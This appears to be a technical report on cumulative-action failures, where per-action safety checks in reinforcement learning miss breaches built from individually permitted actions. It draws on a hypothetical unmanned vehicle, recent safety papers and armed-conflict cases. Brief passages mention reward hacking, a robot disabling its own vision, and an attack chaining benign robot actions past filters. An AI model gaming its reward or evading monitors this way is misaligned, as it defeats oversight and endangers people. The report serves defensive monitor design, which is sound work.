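# Cumulative-action failures in reinforcement learning: safety policies broken by combinations of permitted actions

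## How permitted actions add up to a breach

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The people who deploy such a program usually also want it to obey certain prohibitions, and the simplest way to enforce a prohibition is to test each action just before it takes effect and block the bad ones. This works if a particular action is bad in itself, but it can't prevent a cumulative-action failure, in which several actions together break the rule even though each is acceptable on its own and passes the test.

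### Agents, policies and trajectories

At each step, a program called the *agent* receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*.

Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, built such an agent for a real unmanned ground vehicle, the Milrem THeMIS. The agent had to get the vehicle to its destination in time while a simulated attacker kept switching components on and off. The state recorded which components, such as the force brake and generator, were on, and whether the vehicle was standing still, driving or at its goal. The agent could turn a component on or off, publish a correct heading or trajectory to the vehicle's other systems, or do nothing. It earned 1 point for each step the vehicle was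 driving and 50 for reaching the goal, and lost 10 if time ran out.

The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). The goal of training is to find the behaviour with the highest expected total reward, normally with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost, and the agent must maximise reward while keeping expected total cost under a limit.

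The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that matters. Cumulative-action failures occur when a safety check uses a state that omits some of this information.

Training produces a mapping from each state to a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning researchers call this mapping a policy, as *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) does. In ordinary English, a policy is a rule that someone sets. Safety work needs both ideas, so this report calls the mapping the *learned policy* and the rule about what the agent must not do the *safety policy*. An agent can have a learned policy even if no one has written a safety policy for it.

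### A vehicle with four commands

In a hypothetical example, an agent controls an unmanned vehicle under a safety policy that forbids targeting civilians. Madsen and colleagues report no breach of this kind, though their agent used similarly low-level commands to switch a brake on or off and publish a heading. The agent in the example has four commands.

- **d** routes the vehicle through a place where people are.
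- **v** raises its speed.
- **b** suspends automatic braking.
- **n** does nothing.

The commands d, v and b all have ordinary uses. Madsen and colleagues note that some of the THeMIS vehicles in Ukraine were configured to evacuate casualties. A vehicle doing that job has to go where people are. Speed is useful on an open road. An operator may want to turn off automatic braking when tall grass or dust keeps triggering it.

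The example also treats any two of the three commands as acceptable together. The vehicle may drive fast through a village with its automatic braking on, drive slowly through a village with the braking off, or drive fast over empty ground with the braking off. With all three commands, the vehicle drives fast toward people and no automatic system will stop it. A stricter safety policy might forbid one of the pairs, which would change the numbers.

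The vehicle's *per-action check* passes or blocks commands one at a time, without regard to earlier ones, and it passes all four.

Now suppose a run consists of three commands and no command undoes another. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences. A breach needs d, v and b once each, in any order, so 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 sequences breach and 58 are harmless. In each of the 6, the last command is the *completing action*, the permitted action that turns an allowed history into a breach. Any of the three commands can fill this role, such as b after d and v, or v after b and d.

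The per-action check can only control which commands it passes, so to stop all 6 breaches it has to ban d, v or b entirely. Banning d leaves three commands, which give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sequences, so the ban rules out 37. Only 6 of those were breaches. The other 31 were more than half of all the harmless sequences available to the vehicle. Banning v or b instead rules out the same number.

Longer runs make the problem worse. With ten commands there are 1,048,576 possible sequences, of which 874,500 contain d, v and b at least once each. Banning d would then preserve 59,049 of the 174,076 harmless sequences, about a third. These counts do not measure how often an agent would produce each sequence, since a trained agent does not choose at random. If the reward favours early arrival, training may well push the agent towards high speed and fewer stops, where the breaches occur.

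### The limit of checking commands one by one

The vehicle example is one case of a general result. Let P be the set of commands that a per-action check passes. The check then lets through every sequence built from commands in P, and no others. A check on commands alone can therefore block every breach and nothing else only if the sequences the prohibition allows are exactly those that can be built from some fixed set of commands.

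Anyone writing a prohibition can use this to test quickly whether a lossless per-action check exists. They list every command that occurs in at least one allowed sequence. A lossless check must pass all of these commands, so if they can also make up a forbidden sequence, no such check exists. For the vehicle, the sequences d n n, v n n and b n n are all allowed, so a lossless check would have to pass d, v, b and n, which would also let through the forbidden sequence d v b.

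Refining the check does not help if it still has no memory. Even if it receives the step number and can pass different commands at different steps, its best option is to ban the same one of d, v and b at every step, which lets 27 sequences through. Any other arrangement that stops all 6 breaches lets through 16 at most. Replacing the yes or no with a risk score does not help either. The score of v on its own is the same whether or not d and b came before it, so a threshold low enough to stop v when it would complete a breach also stops it on the open road. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a scheme for deciding which actions a software agent may take, argues that any policy engine that evaluates each request in isolation lacks the information to place the request in a sequence, and that adjusting thresholds or weights cannot supply it.

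*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) describes the same mismatch formally. Whether a run is admissible depends on the full trajectory, but the enforcement signal depends on individual actions. The paper claims that every current practical mechanism has this limitation, listing permission checks, guardrail classifiers, schema validators and policy engines. The claim is plausible as a description of common practice but too strong as a universal one, because *Agent Control Protocol*, from a month earlier, already computes each decision from the record of past interactions.

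### Is this only a poor choice of state?

Readers who know reinforcement learning may object that the Markov assumption requires the state to contain everything that matters. If earlier commands matter, they may argue, the designer should have included them in the state, which would have solved the problem.

The objection is formally right. A *sequence rule* is a safety policy under which whether an action is permitted depends on earlier actions as well as the current one. Adding the full list of past actions to the state turns any sequence rule into a per-action rule that blocks action a if the list followed by a is a forbidden sequence. The new rule depends only on the current state and action, as the Markov model requires.

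The vehicle needs to store only three yes-or-no entries, rather than the full list, to record whether d, v and b have each occurred. Seven of the eight possible combinations are allowed, and the vehicle blocks any command that would complete the eighth, in which all three have occurred. This rule allows all 58 harmless sequences and stops all 6 breaches at their last command.

The objection also gains support from real vehicles, whose own systems hold the current route, speed and brake status. A check with access to those readings would not need a record of past commands. The per-action check in the example fails because it receives only the command.

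In practice, then, the checker's ability to detect a breach depends on what it receives and stores. It may run in a separate module that receives only the command stream. A command may take effect after a delay, so the readings do not yet show its effect. Some facts are not reflected in the vehicle's physical state at all, such as whether an operator confirmed ten minutes ago that a street was empty. In each case, someone has to decide in advance that the information matters and arrange for the checker to keep it.

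A rule that remembers only part of a run can block harmless sequences along with breaches. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for groups of software agents, keeps a running record of the types of action an agent has taken and lets the rule's author prohibit pairs of types. For the vehicle, the author could forbid d and v in the same run, which would stop all 6 breaches but also forbid 12 harmless sequences. The design also accepts ordered lists of three or more types, for attacks in which no single pair is prohibited. The vehicle rule has this form and would need six lists, one for each order of d, v and b.

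| What the checker stores | Rule | Sequences forbidden | Harmless ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No d at all | 37 | 31 |
| Whether d and v have occurred | No d together with v | 18 | 12 |
| Whether d, v and b have occurred | No completing action | 6 | 0 |

For the vehicle, a checker that stores only the last k commands fails, however large k is. The agent can issue d and v, then n for k steps, then b. When the checker evaluates b, the stored commands are all n, exactly as they would be in a run where b is harmless. In some settings, a window does work if it is long enough. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) proves that for every k from 2 upwards, there is a safety property and a setting in which an agent can keep the property if its choices depend on the last k states, but not if they depend on only the last k − 1. No single window length therefore works for all rules.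 What to store depends on the rule, which is one reason to write rules as automata, small machines whose states are the items worth storing.

### Definitions that go step by step

Formal definitions of safety published in 2026 still judge a trajectory one step at a time. This is valid if the state includes enough information about earlier actions, but the definitions do not specify whether it does.

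In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) propose a method for retraining an agent on a new task while keeping it safe on the old one. A function U(s, a) labels an action unsafe in a given state if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. A state is safety-critical if at least one action in it is labelled unsafe. A learned policy is safe if its most probable action in every safety-critical state is safe. Anisimov and colleagues state that enforcing this condition guarantees safety along any trajectory of the updated agent in the original task.

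In the test worlds, the inference from safe states to safe trajectories is valid. One of these worlds is Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, where the state consists of the agent's location and a marker for the task. Whether a move to the left ends in a hole depends only on the agent's current square, so the state doesn't need to record earlier moves.

For the vehicle, the result of applying the same definition depends on what the state includes. If the state is only the vehicle's location, "driving fast at people with the brakes suspended" is not a state, so there is nothing for U to label, and an agent that issues d, v and b counts as safe. If the state includes the three yes-or-no entries, there are three safety-critical states, those in which two of the three commands are in force. Each has exactly one unsafe action, the missing third command. The definition then catches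 all 6 breaches, and n is always available as a safe alternative.

*SAFEADAPT* also shows that an agent can score well on safety step by step and produce mostly unsafe trajectories. After ordinary retraining on a 4 × 4 Frozen Lake, the agent still chose safely in 88% of the old task's safety-critical states, but only 10% of its trajectories there were safe, averaged over ten repetitions. The state held enough information and the labels were correct, but unsafe choices in a few states made most runs unsafe. The method Anisimov and colleagues propose kept both figures at 100%.

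A second case, from robotics, is *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), which puts two gates between a robot and the language model that plans its movements. One gate tests whether an action is physically safe, and the other tests whether it falls within a mission that an operator has signed. The paper's safety policy is a function S(s, a) that equals 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. (Here "safety policy" means a rule, whereas the "safe policy" of *SAFEADAPT* is a learned policy that meets a test.) A trace, the paper's word for a trajectory, is safe when S equals 1 at every step and authorized when every action is within the mission when the robot takes it.

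Chepuri and Srivastava then prove that a controller which executes only actions both gates accept will produce only safe and authorized traces. The proof is by induction. The first action passes both gates, and adding an accepted action to a safe and authorized trace keeps it safe and authorized. The proof is correct, and it is easy because a safe trace is defined as a sequence of safe steps. Suppose the state that S reads omits the route, the speed and the brakes. Then d v b is a safe trace, and the theorem covers it. The paper likewise measures how far a plan departs from its mission by the largest departure of any single action, so a plan made up only of authorized actions scores zero.

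*AuthGuard-R* keeps more state than these definitions suggest. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, authority is "also stateful", so an action may be allowed before the robot picks up a package and forbidden after delivery, and a one-time permission expires once used. A registry stores each mission's status and can hold a step counter. Entries like these could encode the vehicle rule, but only if someone thinks to add them. In an early trial, the gate accepted a return to base that should have required a low battery, because the mission policy did not contain that condition. After Chepuri and Srivastava added it, the gate rejected the same action on replay. They rightly conclude that a gate can enforce the policy it has but cannot infer a restriction that nobody encoded.

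*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) follows the same pattern, requiring every state of a trajectory to lie in a set of admissible states. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) starts from a similar set and points out that a state can be safe now and still lead to a violation later, for example because the machine has limited power to correct itself. A vehicle already moving too fast to stop before a wall is in such a state. This difficulty is separate from the one in the example. The vehicle needs a check that looks ahead, whereas the agent with four commands can always stay within the rule by choosing n, provided the check has a record of what came before.

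*SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for robots that carry out household tasks, evaluates three types of constraint on a sequence of actions rather than on individual actions. A factual constraint must hold in every state. In the paper's example of a violation, a blade spins while a hand is inside the machine. A causal constraint fixes an order, such as releasing the pressure in a cooker before opening it. A temporal constraint sets a time window, such as turning off the stove within two steps. In the blade example, the spinning blade and the hand in the machine are each harmless alone, but a test on single states can catch the combination because the state records both.

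### Reward hacking, and the names of the failure

A cumulative-action failure is a fault in how a prohibition is written or enforced, and it can occur even when the reward measures exactly what the designer wanted. This distinguishes it from reward hacking, where the objective is at fault and the agent maximises the reward as written but defeats its purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates reward hacking with a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess.

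The failure has no settled name. In reinforcement learning, the usual terms describe the rule: a constraint is "non-Markovian" or "history-dependent" if checking it requires more than the present state and action. Security researchers speak of properties of traces. "Compositional" violation or failure is also common. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces the idea to software engineering and the study of feature interaction, where components work correctly on their own but malfunction when engineers combine them. Those components exist side by side in a system, while d, v and b are successive acts of one agent, so results about compositional failures do not always apply here.

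*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act in the physical world, describes an attack that combines individually benign robot actions into harmful sequences, which filters that check the language of the instructions miss.

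## Deciding what the prohibition covers: which acts, whose acts, over what time

The rule for the vehicle with four commands was easy to state because the example defined driving fast towards people with the automatic braking off as a breach. To code "do not target civilians", someone must first decide which acts and harms it covers, whether to judge each act or a whole operation, which machines share a record of past actions, and how long that record lasts. Lawyers and armed forces have argued over versions of these questions for decades, so the law of armed conflict is a good place to start.

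### What the law forbids and requires

The basic rule of international humanitarian law is the principle of distinction, under which attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2026 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains how this principle and related rules apply to weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention once a person has activated them.

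Under these rules, an attacker may not direct an attack at civilians, except while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. Indiscriminate attacks, which strike soldiers and civilians alike, are also unlawful. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or cannot limit the weapon's effects. The proportionality rule forbids an attack, even on a genuine military target, if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precautions requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify targets, and call off an attack if it turns out that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

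A rule coded from the words "do not target civilians" covers only attacks directed at civilians. Suppose a commander activates a weapon that fires at troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it. The commander has not aimed at civilians, but the ICRC classes this as an indiscriminate attack. The rule also omits wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects from attack.

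If the vehicle's rule copied the law on attacks, it might not cover the vehicle's driving at all. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Driving through a village is not obviously an act of violence, and the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes systems that are autonomous only in navigation. The duty of constant care is a better model because it applies to military operations in general.

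Lawyers also disagree about when someone must assess an attack. For the ICRC, each time a weapon selects and engages a specific person or object is an attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. Only humans may judge whether an attack is lawful, so the user must make sure at activation that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

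Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, objects that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object the weapon will hit. A person can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. If the weapon chooses its own targets, there is no particular object to verify at activation, and the duty continues until the strike. Sari divides the duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object under the law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the earlier findings describe. He thinks a machine may sometimes carry out all four, whereas the ICRC holds that people cannot delegate the judgement of lawfulness.

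A designer does not have to wait for this dispute to end, because the two positions lead to checks at different times. Under the ICRC's position, people would set limits before the run on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. Under Sari's, the check would take place during the run, up to the moment of engagement. Sari describes a cautious version in which the weapon disengages as soon as it detects a risk to civilians, though he notes that this would severely limit its military usefulness.

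### Intent, foreseeable harm and outcome

"Targeting" implies a purpose. A monitor is the program that follows an agent's actions and reports whether the rule still holds. It receives commands and sensor readings, which don't include the agent's purpose, so the designer has to pick observable facts to stand in for it.

The purposes of the people the sensor observes matter too. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain stays protected, but one who does so to help the enemy loses protection for as long as the participation lasts. Similarly, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to raise one may produce much the same sensor readings.

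Some stand-ins are closer to the legal category than others. Sari compares two weapons. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area, searches for radar emissions that match a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on the source. The emission makes the object a hostile radar, so the match follows the legal category closely. The other weapon, which Sari models on the SPICE-250 guided bomb, recognises targets from learned visual features. Its reliability depends on how well those features correspond to the legally relevant properties.

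No sensor can detect that someone is a civilian the way it can detect a radar's emissions, because the law defines civilians as people who do not belong to the armed forces. A cautious designer can treat every person as a civilian, as the vehicle rule does by referring to places where people are. This rules out some lawful uses of the vehicle, but the rule no longer depends on classifying people.

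The designer also has to decide whether to define a breach by an act's purpose, the harm it could be expected to cause, or the harm it did cause.

A rule on intent forbids acts whose purpose is to harm civilians. For a learned policy, the nearest practical test is to move the people in a simulation and see whether the vehicle follows them. A vehicle might speed through a village because its reward favours early arrival. It would take the same road if the village were empty, so it passes the test, but the people in the road are in just as much danger.

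A rule on foreseeable harm would cover that vehicle, because it forbids an act when the estimated chance of harm is above some limit, but the estimate can be wrong. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, describes an attack in Kunar, Afghanistan, in May 2011. US soldiers at an observation post saw people apparently digging on a ridge near a position from which the soldiers had been attacked before. One person seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence, which killed one girl and wounded four other people, all aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass with metal sickles. A foreseeability rule would have allowed the attack if its estimate had relied on the soldiers' identification.

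A limit on the risk of each act can also fail as risks add up. A rule that allows any act with at most a 1% chance of harming someone also allows a hundred such acts in a row. If each carries a 1% risk and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the risk of the whole run at 1%, the designer would have to limit each of the hundred acts to about 0.01%, or track the accumulated risk and stop the agent when it reaches 1%.

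A rule on outcome counts the harm that occurs. Applying it requires neither a purpose nor a forecast, but it can only be applied after the harm, too late to prevent it. The result also depends on luck. A vehicle that races through a crowd and happens to miss everyone complies with the rule, while one moving at walking pace breaks it by hitting a man who throws himself in front of it. The law on proportionality avoids this dependence on luck by judging an attack on what the attacker could expect beforehand.

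CNA nonetheless wants states to pay more attention to outcomes. It compares the problem to that of early self-driving cars. According to a study it cites, these were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash but were never at fault. They followed the rules of the road but did not allow for bad driving by humans.

If the rule has to block actions before they take effect, foreseeable harm is the most workable basis. Outcomes are still worth logging, because repeated harms that had been estimated at near zero show that the estimates are wrong. Intent matters mainly for judging the people who set the reward and deployed the vehicle. CNA notes that only intentional acts and serious negligence count as war crimes under the law.

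### One act or the whole operation

A proportionality rule compares harm with advantage, and the result can depend on how much of an operation is counted. Ten states have made declarations on this: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom. In the wording the ICRC quotes, military advantage relates to an attack considered "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts".

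This wording is about military advantage, so it affects how proportionality is judged but does not change the ban on targeting civilians. An attacker who directs one strike in ten at civilians has broken that ban, regardless of the military advantage gained from the other nine.

The ICRC adds that an "attack as a whole" must be a finite event with defined limits, and that its strikes must be related, for example because they all help destroy a single composite objective. If several loitering weapons attack radars as part of an assault on an enemy's air-defence system, the commander may weigh each strike's advantage in light of that assault. Without that connection, the commander must judge each strike's advantage separately.

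A coded rule can go wrong here by assessing advantage over a whole operation but harm one strike at a time. Suppose an operation of ten related strikes has an advantage of 5, and each strike has an expected civilian harm of 1, on a scale invented for this example because the law provides none. A check that compares each strike's harm with the whole operation's advantage permits all ten, though their total expected harm is 10, twice the advantage. The designer can prevent this cumulative-action failure by adding up harm over the same set of strikes as advantage.

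*Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) trains an agent to judge engagements one at a time. Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, builds a table of the expected reward for each action in each state. Each state describes one engagement by its civilian injuries and civilian deaths (each low, medium or high), military advantage (also three levels) and damage to civilian objects (yes or no), which gives 54 states. The agent labels each state proportional or disproportional, earning 10 points if the label matches a fixed expert rule and losing 10 if it does not.

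After training, the agent labelled all 54 states correctly, 34 as proportional and 20 as disproportional. This shows that Q-learning can reproduce a small rule table, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle unfamiliar cases, because there are no other states. In a second version, Maathuis counted psychological injury as civilian harm, and this change in definition alone raised the number of disproportional states to 22.

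The training program draws each state at random, so no engagement affects the next, and the state doesn't record harm already done. If the expert rule classifies a combination as proportional, the agent will do the same even the thirtieth time it comes up in a day. That may be acceptable in a tool that advises on single engagements, but a tool for a whole campaign would also need a running total of the harm.

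People can make the same mistake by looking only at the last step. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, some participants have argued that a human should make the final decision to fire. CNA examined recent US operations and concluded that human control over this decision alone would not protect civilians enough. In Afghanistan, misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and it often involved a person judging that the target was a threat.

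CNA found more benefit in earlier decisions. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan worked harder to learn what normal civilian activity looked like in an area. It also placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery and air strikes less often. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time, with no apparent harm to its missions. Conditions in the war were also changing, so the fall alone can't establish how much these measures contributed.

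A check on the last human command alone may miss the act that causes harm. In Iraq in April 2003, a Patriot air-defence system misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator, who had not examined the track, ordered only that the firing units be put into operating mode. A few seconds later the system fired automatically, killing the pilot.

### The Uruzgan air strike

Before a 2010 US air strike in Afghanistan, people combined separate findings into a decision that looked lawful. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) reconstructs the strike from the US military's transcripts and interviews. The advocacy group Article 36 published the study as part of an argument that obeying the law of armed conflict does not protect civilians enough.

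Early on 21 February, a US special forces team and its Afghan partners landed near a village in Uruzgan province to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that fighters were gathering to attack them. A few miles to the north, a gunship crew spotted three vehicles driving towards the village. Only their presence in the area connected the vehicles to the messages, but the controller directing aircraft from the ground called them "bad" and said the team would have to work on getting "enough to engage".

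The rules of engagement allowed a strike if the people in the vehicles showed hostile intent. Over nearly four hours, the crew of a Predator drone and the controller built the case for hostile intent from weapons, the passengers' age and sex, and the vehicles' movements.

At first the crew saw no weapons, and one of them attributed this to the men hiding weapons in their clothes. After about an hour and a half, the crew and image analysts in Florida reported two rifles. The analysts had also reported a child, which the crew disputed. Two hours after that report, the pilot told the controller of "two possible children". Within a couple of minutes the crew and controller were calling them adolescents, and the controller remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

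By then the vehicles had turned west, away from the team. The crew and controller considered that the vehicles might be circling round to attack from the side. Under the rules of engagement, an imminent threat did not have to be immediate, so this explanation could apply for as long as the vehicles kept driving.

At 08:46, helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. The passengers were unarmed civilians, including women and children, who were travelling together for safety through Taliban territory. Village elders counted 23 dead, while US investigators identified 15 or 16. The vehicles had been driving away from the team for almost three hours and were 12 or 21 kilometres from it. Holder gives both distances, and CNA's shorter account gives 12. The US military's investigation found no breach of the law or the rules of engagement, but found that the strike went against the intention of a 2009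 order to reduce civilian harm.

The findings in Uruzgan accumulated much as the vehicle's three yes-or-no entries do, but each new finding brought the crew closer to permission to fire, whereas each new entry in the vehicle rule brings the agent closer to being blocked. The finding of hostile movement remained in place even after the vehicles in Uruzgan had turned away. When a record of past findings can authorise an action, the record's designer has to specify what evidence cancels each finding.

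The Uruzgan case differs from that of a learning agent at the final step. A missile strike is plainly dangerous, so any per-action check would have flagged it, but it went ahead because the evidence for it was wrong. In the vehicle example, all the information is correct and the last command looks ordinary. The people involved in Uruzgan had also decided that the passengers were Taliban before they had evidence, and any of them could have questioned this. A learned policy has no such shared conviction, although rewarding it for finding grounds to fire could train a similar habit into it. Holder also warns that this is a single case, with no comparable records to show how common such conduct is.

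### One vehicle or the whole fleet

Several machines can break a rule together even though each one obeys it. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021), a paper on the logic of forced choices, gives an example in which two self-driving cars, *a* and *b*, are approaching four pedestrians stranded on a highway and cannot stop in time. Each car can pull left, go straight, or pull right into a bus.

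The cars follow a policy based on a 2016 remark by a Mercedes-Benz manager, which the company later retracted, that a car should first save the people inside it. Naumov and Yew read this as a ban on any action that is guaranteed to kill the car's own passengers when the car has an alternative that is not. Pulling right is guaranteed to kill them, so each car may only pull left or go straight, which gives the pair four combinations of permitted actions.

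| Car *a* | Car *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | The pedestrians die |
| Straight | Straight | The pedestrians die |
| Left | Straight | The cars collide and their passengers die |
| Straight | Left | The cars collide and their passengers die |

If the policy binds each car separately, it allows all four combinations. Neither going left nor going straight is guaranteed to kill a car's own passengers, because the result depends on the other car. If the policy binds the two cars jointly, it rules out both collisions, and the pedestrians die in every remaining case. Naumov and Yew think the manager meant the policy to bind each car separately. They point out that a joint policy might let a fleet sacrifice one passenger to save two in another of its cars.

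The joint version is stricter in protecting the people the policy covers, but here those people are the passengers, so it is not automatically the safer version. A rule to protect civilians would have to cover the people outside the vehicles.

For an unmanned fleet, the right scope depends on how the harm arises. A rule against speeding through a village with automatic braking off needs a separate record for each vehicle. A pooled record would wrongly show a breach if one vehicle were driving slowly through a village, a second were speeding across empty ground, and a third had its automatic braking off in a field. Each vehicle's record should include commands from every program that controls it. Otherwise, one program could choose the route and speed while another switched off the braking, and neither program's record would contain the full combination.

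A limit on a total can fail if it applies to each vehicle separately. If each vehicle may make ten trips a day through a market, a fleet of twenty may make two hundred, and all of them affect the people in the market. A limit meant to protect the market therefore has to count the fleet's trips together.

One example of harm at the scale of a fleet comes from international humanitarian law, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that weapons which attack people but cannot recognise that someone is wounded or surrendering may break this rule, particularly in swarms or other large-scale use, because repeated strikes would hit people who were already out of the fight.

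### How long the record lasts

Any limit on a total needs a period of time, and the way a rule measures that period can create a loophole. Suppose a vehicle may drive at most 1,000 metres a day on streets where people are present, and its counter resets at midnight. At 60 kilometres an hour, it covers 1,000 metres in a minute. It can use one day's allowance between 23:59 and midnight and the next day's by 00:01, driving 2,000 metres in two minutes without breaking the rule.

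A rolling window closes this gap by adding up the distance over the previous 24 hours at every moment. At midnight the total is already 1,000 metres, so the vehicle has to keep off these streets until 23:59 the next evening, when the earliest metres start to drop out of the window.

An exact rolling limit needs more memory than a daily limit, because it requires the time of every stretch driven instead of a single counter. A designer can save memory by storing hourly totals, but then has to accept a sum that is sometimes too low or one that is sometimes too high. Adding the current hour to the previous 23 drops some driving too early. For example, metres driven at 23:59 leave the total at 23:00 the next day, 59 minutes before they should. Adding the current hour to the previous 24 never drops anything early, but may restrict the vehicle for up to an hour longer than the rule requires.

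Even an exact rolling window lets the vehicle use its full allowance every day, or 365,000 metres a year. If the harm builds up slowly, as wear on a road does, the rule also needs a longer window or a lifetime total.

Some entries should stay in the record until their effect is reversed, however long that takes. If an operator suspends automatic braking on Monday and nobody restores it, it is still off on Friday. The monitor should keep the record of that command until the braking is on again, even if the vehicle restarts or begins a new mission in the meantime. A monitor that clears its memory at the start of each mission would lose the entry while the braking was still off.

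In law, too, a status often lasts only as long as the facts that justify it. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is in that use. Sari cites Danish and Norwegian military manuals under which commanders must keep reassessing a target until they attack it, even if it is on an approved list. In code, a finding that permits an action should likewise lapse unless fresh evidence renews it.

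The period can be longer still when an act causes delayed harm. The proportionality assessment has to include indirect harm, such as the effects of damage to a city's infrastructure. The ICRC sets no limit on how late or how far away this harm can occur, as long as the attack causes it and the attacker could reasonably foresee it. A monitor with 24 hours of memory cannot trace an effect that appears a month later. The operator therefore needs to keep a full log for investigators, separate from the short record that the monitor uses to block actions.

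Another approach is to limit how long an agent may act on its own. Takayuki Osogami argued in a 2025 position paper that regulation of AI agents should depend on the extent of their autonomous operation, measured by their sequences of actions, rather than on the computing power behind them. The four-command vehicle gives this idea some support. The forbidden combination occurs in a far larger share of the possible ten-command sequences than of the three-command ones, so a longer run without human review leaves more room for a breach.

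Length is a poor measure of harm, though. The vehicle can break its rule in three commands, while ten thousand commands to do nothing are harmless. Length also depends on how the designer divides up the actions. If a single command sets the route, raises the speed and suspends the braking, the same breach takes only one action. A cap on length can ensure that a person reviews the run at regular intervals, but the rule still has to describe the harm.

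Before anyone writes code, the people responsible for the prohibition should record their decisions on these points, with their reasons:

- which acts the rule covers (attacks only, or all movement) and whom it protects, including wounded and surrendering soldiers
- which observable facts stand in for "civilian" and "target", and in which known cases they give the wrong answer
- whether a breach depends on purpose, foreseeable harm or outcome, and how much risk is acceptable per act and per run
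- over which set of acts the rule adds up harm, and whether it adds up advantage over the same set
- whether each record belongs to a vehicle or to the fleet
- what creates, renews and cancels each entry, and which window applies to each total

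## Writing the prohibition as a rule over sequences

Once those decisions are recorded, a programmer has to turn them into a rule that a monitor can evaluate after every action. The form of the rule determines how much the monitor has to store, from a single yes-or-no value to a number it keeps updating.

### Forms of sequence rule

Most prohibitions on sequences take one of four forms or combine several of them. In the table, t is the current step, aᵢ is the i-th action, c(aᵢ) is the cost the rule assigns to that action, and pᵢ is the estimated chance that the action harms someone.

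| Form | A breach occurs when | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination in any order | every action in a set {x, y, …} has occurred | one yes-or-no entry per action | A cleaning robot may not put both bleach and descaler in a bucket |
| Order | A has occurred and B comes later | one entry, for A | The robot may not wipe the toilet and then the worktop |
| Running total | c(a₁) + … + c(aₜ) > C | one number | A vehicle may cross a market at most ten times |
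| Accumulated risk | 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₜ) > r | one number | A drone may expose the people below it to at most a 1% risk per run |

An order rule can also forbid B until A has happened. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) mentions a home appliance scheduler that may not schedule the dryer before the washer. This rule also takes one entry.

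A running total can detect a violation that isn't visible in any single state. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, give the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a set period exceeds a limit. They therefore label whole or partial trajectories, rather than states, as "safe" or "unsafe". If the period is the whole run, the monitor only has to store the total distance and time so far. A rolling window takes more memory.

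Risks add up even when each is much smaller than the 1% in the earlier example of a hundred acts. With 200 independent actions at 0.1% each, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18.1%. To keep the risk of the whole run at 1%, a fixed limit on each action's risk would have to be about 0.005%.

A monitor that tracks the accumulated risk can be more flexible. It could allow ten of the 0.1% actions, which bring the total to just under 1%, and refuse the eleventh, which would take it to 1.09%. The agent could still take any number of actions that carry no risk. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a limit on a running total, where each action adds −ln(1 − pᵢ) and the total may not exceed −ln(1 − r).

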